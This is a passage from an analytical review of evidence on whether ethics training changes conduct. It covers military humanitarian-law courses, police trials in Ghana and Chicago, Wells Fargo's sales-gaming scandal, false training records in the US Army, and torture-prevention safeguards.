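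The veterans also tended to report better protection of civilians in units whose leaders stressed ethics, for example by saying that this was part of "who we are as American soldiers". The link remained after Bell accounted for the unit's discipline and morale, enemy threat, time under fire, population density and the year. This makes easier deployments a less likely explanation, but the same veteran described both the leader and the unit, so their opinion of one may have affected their account of the other.

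The adjustments also can't establish whether a lieutenant's words or his platoon's conduct came first. A lieutenant whose platoon already treated civilians well could easily praise that conduct as part of being an American soldier, while one whose platoon ignored him might have given up. To learn whether the lieutenant's words changed the platoon's conduct, researchers would need a separate record of how it behaved before he arrived.

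Training can also create conflicts between the principles it teaches. In the working paper *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) observes that the United States teaches foreign armies both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authority. Officers can't do both when a government orders its army to attack its own citizens. Joyce argues that this conflict is one reason violations follow such training, along with lessons that trainees did not absorb and governments whose interests differ from those of the United States. More hours of the same teaching would not help an officer who accepts both principles but does not know which takes priority.

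### Rules or values

Armies disagree about whether to teach humanitarian law mainly as a set of rules with penalties or as part of what it means to be a good soldier. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* notes that states have a treaty duty to train their troops but can each choose between these approaches. The Red Cross has changed its position on this.

In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, a study for the ICRC, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) favoured teaching soldiers rules. They reviewed earlier research on soldiers and analysed a survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also questioned around a hundred current or former combatants in each of four places: Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Almost everywhere, people accepted general principles such as the ban on attacking civilians. Agreement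 weakened when they were asked about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that combatants break the rules because they conform to their group, defer to their superiors and find excuses, such as the enemy's own crimes, rather than because they lack humanitarian values. In the journal version of the study, they point out that a combatant can know an act is illegal and still think it legitimate. They thought violations came more often from a superior's silent permission, or from the lack of a specific order to respect the law, than from direct orders to break it.

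They therefore recommended that the ICRC treat humanitarian law as a legal and political matter, not a moral one, and concentrate on the rules more than on the values behind them. They said proper training should be combined with strict orders and effective punishment. They argued that it was a mistake to think of the combatant as "morally autonomous". A soldier told to follow his conscience can decide that this enemy does not deserve mercy, which is much harder to do when he has been ordered to hand over every prisoner.

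The evidence supports the explanation of why combatants break the rules better than it supports the proposed remedy. The surveys recorded what combatants said about the rules and how they justified breaking them, but did not compare forces that taught rules with forces that taught values, or strict punishment with lax punishment. The claim that combatants surrender their moral judgement also relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, but many people in those experiments refused when they had to inflict the pain directly.

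Dale Stephens, a legal scholar, challenged this approach in *Behaviour in war* (2015). He argued that because rules such as the ban on excessive harm to civilians are vague, a commander's own ethics will influence how he applies them, whatever his instructor taught. Stephens also worried that soldiers could hide behind legal language and stop noticing what they were doing to people. He thought a course that leaves out values makes this more likely.

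The ICRC moved closer to this position in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which concluded that restraint is more likely to last when soldiers make it part of their identity, thinking not just "it is against the law" but "it is not who we are". The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, describes an experiment from this research. Researchers gave groups of soldiers the same imaginary mission but different information about it. Soldiers who were told that most of their unit thought the mission was unethical were on average about neutral towards it. Those who were also given a legal officer's advice opposed the mission, officers most strongly.

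The experiment supports both sides of the dispute, because legal advice and the opinion of comrades had the greatest effect when combined. It also raises a practical difficulty for armies, because officers responded most, whereas the men who reportedly gave the orders in the Australian killings in Afghanistan were corporals and sergeants. Soldiers in the experiment also only had to say whether they supported an imaginary mission, not defy a patrol commander.

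Peer pressure can also work against the law. In the Australian patrols, a strong group identity helped persuade junior soldiers to kill prisoners. Teaching a recruit that this is "not who we are" fails if he soon learns that his patrol sees it as part of its identity. An army that relies on identity therefore has to influence the people who define it day to day, especially experienced sergeants. Prescott (2021), in *Empirical Assessment in IHL Education and Training*, connects research on training with the role of military leaders in building a culture of compliance based on values.

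The Iraq course can't settle the dispute, because it combined both approaches. Leaders explained the law, the rules of engagement and the consequences of killing civilians, and discussed the army's values. Soldiers heard what their own superior expected of them, as Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard would recommend, and they heard it in a discussion with the people they fought beside, which fits the 2018 study. Warner and colleagues think the discussion led by superiors mattered more than the choice of films and changed the culture of the units. That is plausible, but they did not compare the course with one that used the same material without a leader or without a discussion.

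Bell's results can't separate the effects of the approaches either, because what he calls training in humanitarian law includes ethics and military law, and the academy teaches more of everything. The veterans he studied linked better treatment of civilians to leaders who talked about values, which is some evidence against the idea that such talk does harm. But leaders who talk about values may also give clearer orders and punish breaches more reliably, and Bell's adjustment for unit discipline would remove only part of that effect.

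The better approach may depend on the rule. The ban on killing prisoners is clear, and the soldiers who broke it in Afghanistan knew the rule, so more reliable detection and punishment would probably have done more than discussing its meaning again. Values matter more in cases such as the outpost next to a house, where the law allows several choices and orders cannot cover every situation.

Neither approach would necessarily prevent a mistake. The crew of the American aircraft that destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believed they were firing at a different building, which insurgents had reportedly occupied. American military investigators criticised the crew for failing to exercise judgement when what they saw did not match the description they had received. Even a crew that knows the law and wants to obey it needs practice in noticing such a mismatch and stopping to check.

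An army could test the two approaches by randomly assigning units to discuss either orders and penalties or values and identity. The units' own leaders would teach both courses, which would be the same length. Warner and colleagues considered a randomised study impossible in the middle of a war. Comparing two courses would at least leave no unit untrained, and a session of 60 to 90 minutes is short enough to fit into a deployment.

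## Rehearsal and professional identity in police training

Randomised trials are easier to run in a police force than in a war, and two forces have randomly chosen which officers or districts to offer a course. A course for traffic police in Ghana tried to get officers to see honesty as part of being an officer, so that taking a bribe would feel like betraying themselves. A course in Chicago had officers practise judging confusing and threatening situations, so that they could still think clearly when angry or afraid. In the decision model, the Ghanaian course mainly tried to raise officers' reluctance to break a rule (M), and the Chicago course mainly tried to maintain their attention to it (a).

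### A new identity for traffic police in Ghana

Traffic police in Ghana have many opportunities to take bribes. An officer who pursues an offence has to send the driver to court, so the driver can avoid a lot of trouble by paying to be let go. About a third of people who come into contact with the police have to give them a bribe, a gift or a favour. Better pay does not seem to have helped. Police salaries doubled in 2010, but researchers who followed lorries between Ghana and Burkina Faso found that bribery then increased.

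Harris and colleagues randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts in the Accra region for a course called "Proud to Belong". Officers on road duty during the two training weeks could not attend, so only about half the officers in the chosen districts took part. The police said duty rotas were random, but attendees were slightly younger and more junior than non-attendees. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore the safest estimate.

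The course was held on two days, a week apart. On the first day, officers recalled why they had joined the police and compared the officer they had hoped to become with the average officer today. They also discussed difficult cases. In one, an officer wants to search a car for drugs, but the driver is influential and phones the officer's supervisor, who tells the officer to let the driver go.

The second day was about a new shared identity, "Agent of Change". Officers did team exercises and watched a film about Brazil's highway police, where corruption had been normal until a group of officers and a new chief changed that. Each officer wrote down a goal to carry in their wallet, and the whole class made up a dance inspired by the Māori haka. The instructor, a former inspector from the Brazilian force, sent the officers monthly WhatsApp reminders for about six months afterwards. In December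 2019 the police gave them certificates and "Agent of Change" pins at a ceremony.

Twenty months after the course, the researchers interviewed 412 officers by phone. Trained officers scored modestly higher than officers in the comparison districts, by 0.27 standard deviations on an index of values and 0.24 on an index of attitudes to citizens. Some questions, such as whether an organisation's norms can change, were close to the course content, so trained officers may have remembered the right answer without believing it. A better test would put officers at some disadvantage for giving the approved answer.

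### What the coin game measured

At the end of the interview, each officer flipped a coin four times in private and told the interviewer how many tails had come up. Each reported tail earned 10 cedis, a little less than an officer's average hourly wage. Honest officers would report two tails on average, so researchers can estimate how much a group exaggerates even though they can't tell which members lied.

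Lying in such games was common before the course. In an earlier version, officers thought of a number, rolled a die and earned money if they said the two matched. About 61 per cent claimed a match, although only one in six would have had one by chance. If everyone with a real match reported it, roughly 54 per cent of the others lied.

The coin game gave these results, adjusted for differences between officers:

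| Outcome | If everyone were honest | Comparison districts | Effect of offering the course | Effect on those trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported exactly three tails | 25% | 46.1% | −8.0 points | −17.3 points |
| Reported more than two tails | 31.3% | 61.0% | −10.9 points | −23.3 points |
| Average payment | 20 cedis | 25.5 cedis | −0.8 cedis | −1.7 cedis |

The fall in reports of exactly three tails is the clearest result, though it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent significance threshold after correction for the small number of districts. The change in the average payment is too small to distinguish from zero. Officers in the chosen districts who had missed the course reported about as many high scores as officers in the comparison districts.

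The course seems to have reduced bold lies more than lying in general. The published averages imply that at most about 15 per cent of officers in the chosen districts reported no tails or only one, whereas honest reporting would put the figure at about 31 per cent. Some officers who flipped fewer than two tails therefore probably claimed two, the most believable answer, which is a smaller exaggeration than claiming three or four.

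Even so, the result is better evidence than the survey answers, because officers who claimed fewer tails gave up money. The interviewers also never mentioned the course. When Harris and colleagues added 133 officers from the large central district to the comparison group, the effects were similar and statistically clearer, although that district was not part of the random draw.

It is less certain that the new identity caused the improvement. Before the course, about 60 per cent of officers said they had joined the police to serve their community, and the course raised the values score only among them. This suggests that the course can revive a motive but not create one. But in the coin game, the effect did not clearly differ between these officers and the rest. The course also taught communication and singled officers out for praise, and the comparison districts received no alternative course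 of the same length, so a course without the "Agent of Change" identity might have worked as well.

### Why the improvement on the road did not last

Harris and colleagues had planned to send observers on minibuses to record what happened when the police stopped them, but the pandemic prevented this, so they used monthly records of cases, convictions and fines instead. They could identify only 17 districts in the records as trained or untrained, and only four of those were comparison districts.

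Before the course, officers in the comparison districts filed an average of 0.19 cases each per month. The course raised the monthly figure in the trained districts by an estimated 0.26 during the first three months afterwards, which in a district with 17 officers would mean about four more cases a month on top of the usual three. Fines also rose and stayed higher for six months. After that the difference disappeared, and there was no detectable effect over the whole period after the course. Even the three-month rise is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for the small number of districts. With only four comparison districts, an unusually quiet summer in one of them could account for part of the rise.

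If the rise was real, it is unclear why it ended while the improvement in the coin game was still present 20 months later. Harris and colleagues suggest that officers needed reminders. The rise came when the WhatsApp groups were most active, and a second one followed the award ceremony. This would fit Park's finding that corporate classes worked for two months. But the timing matches only loosely, because the instructor kept sending messages for about six months, and the second rise came in February and March, after a ceremony in December. The researchers did not read the chats, to protect privacy, so they can't say whether officers who were more active in them also filed more cases.

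Another possibility is that superiors discouraged the officers who had changed. In the two years between the surveys, every junior officer in the comparison districts was promoted, but the rate in the chosen districts was 12 percentage points lower. Senior officers showed no such gap. This is worrying because it suggests that a course can persuade junior officers to behave better and that they can then lose promotions for it. But only about a third of the officers surveyed were junior, so the gap amounts to roughly 11 people. Nobody has shown that those who missed promotion were the ones who had filed more cases or refused bribes, as this explanation requires.

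Drivers in all the districts may also have responded to stricter policing by committing fewer offences or offering fewer bribes. Harris and colleagues consider this less likely, and the low number of cases supports their view. Even during the rise, officers in the trained districts filed less than one case per officer every two months, so few drivers would have noticed the change.

These results may be consistent. Filing a case takes effort as well as honesty, and officers just back from an inspiring course may have worked harder for a few months without changing how often they took bribes. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the records can't distinguish more effort from less corruption. If the officers only worked harder, the course could have made them more honest in a private game for 20 months without affecting bribery.

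The two settings also involve different pressures. An officer plays the coin game alone and loses at most a few hours' pay by being honest. On the road he works with one to three colleagues, some of whom may expect a share of a bribe and may not have taken the course. An officer can therefore be sincere about his new values on the phone and still go along with his colleagues when they take bribes.

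### Practising decisions in Chicago

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) begins with officers who misread a situation. In one example, an officer in a dark alley sees something glint in a shouting man's hand and decides that it is a gun, though it might be a phone. Under stress and time pressure, people tend to act on their first interpretation and overlook evidence against it, so the researchers designed a course that taught officers to look for other explanations.

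Researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago officers to a course of four four-hour sessions, and the rest took other police training. The sessions were usually several weeks apart so that officers could try the methods on duty and discuss the results. Officers learned to recognise when a situation was making them angry or afraid, and practised breathing exercises while listening to recordings of difficult radio calls. They also learned about common errors, such as assuming the worst or taking a stranger's behaviour as a personal insult. One technique was to describe only what a camera could record, such as a man refusing to show his identity card, and leave out whether he meant to be disrespectful.

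The officers then practised in about 12 simulator exercises. Life-sized people appeared on a screen, and a trainer controlled how they responded. The officer could talk to them or use an adapted gun, Taser or pepper spray. About 60 per cent of the scenes were threatening, so the exercises did not teach officers that danger was rare. After each one, the officer had to explain what he thought had happened and why, and the group discussed what he might have missed. Chicago's recruits had trained on simulators since 2014, but without such thorough discussions.

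Four months after the course, the researchers tested both groups. Trained officers gave more varied explanations for the behaviour of a driver who jumped out of his car, and remembered more evidence against their own conclusions about a set of photographs. They also reached those conclusions faster, which the researchers had not expected. Their speed matters because a method that made officers hesitate under time pressure could be dangerous.

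When a man in one video dropped the gun he had fired and raised his hands, trained officers lowered their estimates of the threat and of the appropriate force more than the others did. In the simulator, trained officers were more likely to fire at people who posed a direct and deadly threat, but no more likely to fire at anyone else. They had used the simulator more often than the others, so practice could explain the simulator results. Practice is less likely to explain the results from the photographs and videos, which were new to both groups.

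### Force and arrests on duty

The trial also used police records of what officers did at work. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials and counts Dube among its members, gives these figures for the first four months after the course:

| Incidents per 1,000 officers per month | Comparison group | Officers assigned to the course |
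|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal force | 38.1 | 29.3 |
| Discretionary arrests | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Discretionary arrests of Black people | 31.3 | 22.4 |

Discretionary arrests here are arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, which the officer could often have handled another way. These arrests and the use of non-lethal force both fell by 23 per cent. For force, that is about 38 fewer entries over four months on the records of the 1,059 officers assigned to the course. The fall in discretionary arrests is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the fall in force is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

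Officers' other work, such as traffic stops and gun seizures, did not fall, which suggests that the drop in both figures did not come from officers avoiding people. They also took about half as many days off for injuries. The researchers had not named injuries as an outcome in advance, so that finding needs repeating. Lethal force was too rare to draw any conclusions about it.

The use-of-force figures depend on officers' reports, so they would miss an incident that everyone present concealed. But the department attributes each incident to every officer involved, so trained officers could not improve their records by having a colleague take the lead. This method of counting may understate the benefit of training, because trained and untrained officers worked the same shifts, and when a trained officer calmed someone down, the record of the colleague beside him improved too.

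The benefits appear to have weakened over the year. The estimated effects on use of force were no longer statistically significant after the fourth month, but they were too imprecise for Dube and colleagues to tell whether or when the effect had ended. They recommend refresher courses but did not test them.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training can change conduct under pressure, because it combines random assignment with records from real work. The course helps officers who use force because they have misunderstood a situation or lost their temper, but it offers less to an officer who understands the situation and expects to gain from breaking the rule, like the traffic policeman considering a bribe. The records also count all non-lethal force, lawful or not, so a fall in force does not necessarily mean fewer violations.

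The trial also does not prove that rehearsal caused the improvement, because every officer assigned to the course was offered the same combination of lessons, simulator practice and discussion of their decisions. The comparison group took other police courses, so the improvement is not just the result of spending 16 hours in training. To isolate the value of rehearsal, researchers would need to compare the full course with one that taught the same ideas without the simulator.

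### Procedural justice and implicit bias training

Procedural justice training also tries to improve encounters with the public, but by teaching officers to treat people in ways that earn their trust. The Chicago decision course taught officers how to think about a situation, whether they faced a traffic stop or a gunman, rather than how to behave in it.

The Chicago trial can't establish which approach is better, because every officer in both groups had already completed three courses in procedural justice. The falls in use of force and arrests are therefore what the decision course added to that training, and its effect might have been larger or smaller in a department that had never taught procedural justice. It would also be unwise to compare the 23 per cent fall with the results first claimed for procedural justice training in Chicago, because the study that reported less force and fewer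 complaints has since had a published revision, which Harris and colleagues cite in place of the original.

Implicit bias training tries to reduce the influence of prejudices that officers may not know they have. The decision course had no module on race, yet arrests of Black people for all offences fell by 11 per cent, with no matching change for other groups. Dube and colleagues suggest that stopping a prejudice from affecting an officer's actions may be more effective than trying to remove it. This is plausible, since an officer who looks for a second explanation has less need to rely on a stereotype. But they had planned only to check whether effects varied with the race of the person arrested, and they analysed arrests separately by race at a referee's suggestion. They also did not test a course on bias, so their trial provides no evidence that such courses fail.

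Attitudes may be hardest to change among the officers who face the most pressure. *Effects of police ethics training on ethnic prejudice and social dominance orientation* (2023) followed police officers through an ethics course and found that their ethnic prejudice fell and was still lower a month later. The effect was weaker among officers who dealt more often with victims and perpetrators of crime. The study measured officers' attitudes, not their conduct, but the pattern resembles Park's finding for employees under high pressure.

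### Ethical dilemmas in military exercises

Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, propose adding ethical decisions to the field exercises that armies already hold before a deployment. Soldiers would then practise these decisions in much harsher conditions than a simulator provides.

Some argue that classroom teaching prepares soldiers for calm reasoning that combat does not allow. Stress narrows attention and makes people rely more on emotion and habit. Some research also links lack of sleep to a weaker ability to recognise that a situation raises a moral issue, the same failure Darley and Batson found in some of their hurried students. In the American army's surveys, about 80 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had received training in how to treat non-combatants, but about a quarter had faced ethical situations in Iraq that they did not know how to handle.

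A field exercise can reproduce the tiredness and confusion, and soldiers already take it seriously as preparation for war. Thompson had earlier helped design training in coping with stress on the same principle, after finding that troops found lectures irrelevant when mental health staff with little operational experience gave them. Thompson and Jetly also draw on proposals that some dilemmas should have no right answer, because soldiers will meet situations in which every choice does harm. Such dilemmas would suit the case of the outpost next to a house better than the case of killing prisoners, where soldiers need practice in acting on a right answer that exists.

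The proposal rests on research into stress and on experience with other training, not on a trial of ethical field exercises. It is unclear whether any army has since compared units that trained this way with units that did not. The Chicago trial gives some support to the general idea, since its officers practised under pressure and then used less force at work. But they practised in short sessions at a police academy and were not hungry or exhausted. They were also experienced officers who returned to the same streets between sessions, whereas soldiers might not use what they had practised until months later.

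Rehearsal can also teach the wrong habit. If an exercise rewards a patrol only for taking a position quickly, the soldiers learn to see prisoners and civilians as obstacles. How the patrol treats them has to count towards the result, so that a patrol that abuses a prisoner fails the exercise even if it takes the position.

### Training officers to stop a colleague

An officer may judge a situation correctly and still stand by while a partner beats someone. Some forces therefore teach officers to intervene with colleagues, for example by taking over from a partner who is losing his temper. To do this, officers have to see intervention as part of being a good colleague rather than as disloyalty, and they need to have practised the words and movements because they may have only seconds to act.

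The Ghanaian trial is a reason to doubt that a new identity is enough. Harris and colleagues asked officers whether they knew where to report unethical behaviour, whether they had ever reported any, and how often they discussed it with colleagues. Officers in the districts chosen for the course scored slightly higher on these questions taken together, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for officers' characteristics and earlier answers. The course therefore seems to have made officers somewhat more honest themselves without clearly making them more willing to act against others. Acting against others is harder, since an officer can refuse a bribe quietly but can't report or restrain a colleague without upsetting them.

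However, whether officers report colleagues is only a rough guide to whether they would intervene. An officer who would never report a friend might still grab his arm to stop him, and could see this as protecting the friend's career. Officers may therefore find training in intervention easier to accept. Neither police trial measured how often officers stopped a colleague, so neither can show whether such training works.

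One officer's intervention may not be enough, since two refusals sharply reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments but a single refusal did not in Burger's. If the same is true on patrol or on a raid, training one officer in each team may do little, and a force would do better to train whole teams so that the first person to object can expect support. Supervisors also need to take part. In the Ghanaian case of the influential driver, the officer needed to stop his own superior, and even a constable who has rehearsed what to say may find it hard to say it to someone who can affect his promotion.

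## Leaders, incentives and reporting channels

If a constable challenges a superior and then misses a promotion, his colleagues will learn from it, whatever their instructors told them about speaking up. Staff work out which rules matter partly by watching whom managers promote and dismiss, and how they treat people who complain. Leaders who stressed restraint may have reinforced training in Bell's surveys, while missed promotions may have undone it in Ghana. The American bank Wells Fargo is the best-documented case of a company that taught one thing and rewarded another.

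### What Wells Fargo taught and what it rewarded

For more than a decade, Wells Fargo taught its branch staff not to fake sales and dismissed thousands who did, including some who had opened accounts without customers' permission. After the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles in September 2016, its independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm, which interviewed 100 people. The directors published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

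The training began in 2002, when the bank noticed more "gaming", its word for manipulating or misreporting sales to earn a bonus or meet a goal. A task force created a course, with its own certification, on everyday sales situations, the code of ethics, the consequences of gaming, and how to ask questions or report a problem. After another review in 2011 and 2012, the bank added modules called "Ethically Speaking". In Los Angeles, a regional head introduced a programme about the January sales campaign, when the pressure was greatest.

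Meanwhile, managers set goals that they knew many staff could not reach. They called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regular reports ranked districts by sales, and some managers phoned their subordinates several times a day for the latest figures. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, rising to $500 for 11 sales a day and $800 for 13. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales goals, so a banker who missed the goals risked a bad review as well as losing the bonus.

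Fear seems to have mattered more than bonuses. The law firm read 1,341 internal records about employees who had lost or left their jobs after investigations of sales misconduct. These employees often blamed pressure to sell but rarely mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledge that these accounts may be partly self-serving, since cheating out of fear sounds better than cheating for money. The lawyers also did not choose the records at random. But one of the bank's own investigators had similarly reported in 2004 that staff felt they could not meet their goals without gaming and feared losing their jobs.

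If a banker expected to lose his job for reporting honest figures, his gain from cheating (B in the decision model) was far larger than $250. Abolishing the bonus but keeping the threat of dismissal would therefore have left most of the pressure to cheat in place.

### What 5,300 dismissals revealed

Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations, or roughly 1 per cent of its branch division each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. The directors object that the figure included only people the bank had caught. The figure also grew over time, because the bank kept replacing the people it dismissed and would then dismiss 1 per cent of the replacements.

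The same 1 per cent could mean that one employee in a hundred cheated and the bank caught them all, or that one in ten cheated and the bank caught a tenth of them. In the second case, a banker would still have had a reason to cheat if he thought he was more likely to be fired for missing his goals than for cheating. A large number of dismissals is therefore weak evidence that punishment deters misconduct.

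Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled. Some of that rise could reflect better detection or more willingness to report. But a measure that did not depend on anyone reporting a colleague also worsened. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, which suggests that the bank was opening more accounts that customers did not want.

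The share recovered to more than 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank eased its goals and began to watch sales more closely. But some bankers had manipulated this measure too, by moving customers' money into new accounts to make them look used. Others entered false phone numbers so the bank could not survey customers who might complain. Staff can therefore manipulate checks on sales quality as well as sales figures.

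The courses clearly did not prevent widespread misconduct while the goals remained, but nobody knows how much worse conduct would have been without them, because the bank did not leave a comparable group of branches untrained. The cause of the later improvement is harder to identify, because the bank changed its goals, monitoring and training at about the same time, after newspapers had exposed the problem. The bank also paused some monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, which could have reduced the number of allegations even if conduct had stayed the same.

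Readers have some reason to distrust the directors' account. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticises it as nominally independent but in-house. The directors released it two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, and ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. The directors had an interest in blaming executives more than the board. These concerns matter less for the evidence on training and sales goals, which embarrassed the bank and came largely from its own records.

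### Learning from managers and colleagues

Branch staff also learned from their managers how to get round the rules. Under Pam Conboy, the bank's Arizona region rose from last place to first in sales within two years. The bank held her up as a model, sent other regional leaders to study her methods and had her teach those methods elsewhere. Witnesses said that she or some of her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they did not need. One manager complained that district managers in Arizona were teaching branch managers to open several accounts for a customer on the same day by inventing "false customer needs".

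Employees carried such tricks with them when they moved. One branch manager on the East Coast said he had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. Staff turnover in the division was at least 30 per cent a year, so many bankers were new and learned the job from colleagues who already worked this way.

Wells Fargo employees were learning from their own superiors, as soldiers did in the American army's ethics course in Iraq. If teaching by superiors is effective, it can spread misconduct as well as prevent it. An organisation that wants its leaders to do the training therefore has to choose them carefully, but Wells Fargo often promoted people for high sales.

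### What happened to bad news

Wells Fargo had a telephone line for ethics complaints, and many people used it or wrote to senior managers. But departments dealt with each complaint separately and did not ask why there were so many. John Stumpf, the chief executive, or his assistants passed complaints to subordinates and did not follow them up. The internal auditors rated the bank's controls "Effective" because the bank caught and dismissed staff who broke the rules. The auditors did not interview bankers to find out why they had cheated.

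Managers also kept information from people who could have acted on it. The 2004 investigator had recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The task force left his report's contents out of its memorandum to Carrie Tolstedt, then head of regional banking and later of the whole branch division. In 2012, the head of the West Coast region told the bank's chief risk officer that the goals were unrealistic, and Tolstedt told the regional head to stop talking to him. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice, so this account lacks her side.

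A reporting channel is unlikely to work if staff expect to suffer for using it. The directors found no pattern of retaliation against people who complained about sales practices, but their review was limited and unfinished. Lawyers examined ten case files from 2011 to 2013 and approached 11 former employees, but only three agreed to talk. The bank's outside lawyers also checked files on 885 employees who had either given their names to the ethics line and faced discipline within a year, or told the media that the bank had retaliated against them. They found eight of these files concerning.

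Retaliation is difficult to prove from files. A manager who wanted to punish a complainant could give him a bad review for missing his sales goals, and the paperwork would look normal. Some of the complainants may also have broken rules themselves. Investigators could learn more by comparing how often the bank disciplined complainants and similar colleagues who had not complained. Disputes over dissent at AI companies raise the same difficulty.

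### Training as a source of false reports

A training requirement can itself pressure people to lie. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how this happens in the US Army. Wong and Gerras, both retired officers at the US Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders.

A 2002 study found that army company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a commander who spent every available day on it could have finished only 86 per cent, so none could truthfully report completing it all. Ten years later, the army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found that companies at none of them could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks while preparing for deployment.

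Officers told Wong and Gerras that they could seldom admit to incomplete training, because every other unit was reporting full completion. Most at first denied ever making a false report, but usually began to describe workarounds after about 20 minutes. A nine-man squad would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. One unit in a war zone gathered its soldiers around a radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted this as its quarterly training on sexual assault.

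These examples were volunteered, so they do not show how many certificates are false, but they are a good reason to distrust completion rates. A unit that trains 85 per cent of its members and reports that figure will look worse to headquarters than one that trains half and reports 100 per cent. The Pentagon officers who received such reports said they knew much of the data was wrong.

False records can also mislead researchers. In the opening section's example, half the members attended, and the training had an effect of 10 percentage points on them. If the units had recorded everyone as attending, a researcher would have estimated the effect at 5 points. Researchers can guard against this by asking the trainees themselves, as Warner and colleagues did in Iraq.

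Junior staff may learn from false certificates that their signature means little. One captain recalled that as a new platoon leader he found his platoon sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. The sergeant said they were for mandatory training, and everyone seemed to accept it. Wong and Gerras argue that such experiences lead to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. They think this happens more easily when an officer lies by ticking a box than when he lies to his superior's face. In the decision model, ethical fading would lower a, the attention people pay to their reluctance to break a rule.

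The officers also described false or missing reports about combat. Some had copied old accounts of incidents into new reports to save time. One said companies in his battalion had returned fire without accurate target coordinates, and that people in the battalion knew but did not report it. Firing this way can kill civilians, although he thought the risk was low because the unit was in a remote area.

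False training records may not cause more serious lies, because the same overload could produce both. Some officers said they took care to report accurately when they were under attack or needed to evacuate casualties. A US Army study had already found in 1970 that inaccurate reporting was rampant. But a force can't rely on its members to lie only about harmless things if they disagree about what those are, and the officers did disagree. Some saw no need to report an accidental shot from a soldier's weapon, while others considered that a serious failure of discipline.

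Wong and Gerras recommend that the army cut the number of requirements, check compliance by sampling or audits where it can, and accept honest reports of 85 per cent compliance. The army's figures would then be less impressive, but it would know better who had been trained and would no longer give new officers a reason to lie about completing an ethics course.

### Codes, enforcement and the climate at work

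The comparisons between training and other controls come mostly from surveys. In 2010, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covering more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They found no detectable effect from merely having a code of conduct. People behaved better where organisations enforced the code, and worse where the ethical climate (the shared sense of what is acceptable) encouraged people to put themselves first.

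*Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding on enforcement rests on few studies. Its evidence also suggests that enforcement has more effect on conscientious people, who may need it least. Findings on codes themselves also conflict. Another meta-analysis, on preventing corporate crime, found that codes had a significant benefit, as did enforcement and support from top managers. The CIPD, a British professional body for human resources staff, believes codes do little unless organisations actively enforce them, but it also recommends regular training.

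In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), the business ethics researcher Muel Kaptein looked at a code's content, how often and how well the organisation communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation's work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in the unethical behaviour that employees observed, while the existence of a code alone accounted for very little. The figure measures a statistical association, so improving all of these factors would not necessarily cut misconduct by 32 per cent.

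Employees observed more misconduct in organisations that communicated about their codes more often, but a survey at one point in time can't show why. Too many reminders could make people cynical, especially if managers ignore the rules themselves. The misconduct could also have prompted the reminders, because companies often send more of them after a scandal. Wells Fargo added training when it found more gaming, so a survey taken then would have linked more training with more misconduct even if every course had helped. Reminders may also teach employees to recognise breaches they would once have overlooked.

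Kaptein's later survey of 5,065 employees of American companies found less misconduct where companies had more comprehensive ethics programmes. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have such programmes, and it is unclear how much of the difference was due to training.

### What reduces torture

For *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver, Lisa Handley and local researchers compared 16 countries over about 30 years. The measures most strongly linked to less torture were safeguards in the first hours and days of custody, such as holding people only in official places, telling their families promptly and letting them see a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers came next, and visits by independent monitors also helped. Bodies that handled complaints had no measurable effect.

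Officials' actual practice mattered more than their legal obligations. A right to a lawyer, for example, protects a prisoner only if the police let the lawyer in. The safeguards can work without persuading an interrogator that torture is wrong, because they make it harder for him to be alone with a prisoner and easier for others to discover what he has done. In the decision model, they raise the chance of punishment (p) and reduce the opportunity to offend.

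Sixteen countries are too few to separate all the possible causes, and a government that lets lawyers into police stations may also want torture to stop. The result on complaints may reflect weak complaints bodies, or prisoners too frightened to use them. But the study is a good reason for a police force to make sure prisoners can see lawyers before it spends more on human rights lectures.

### The case that training is cosmetic

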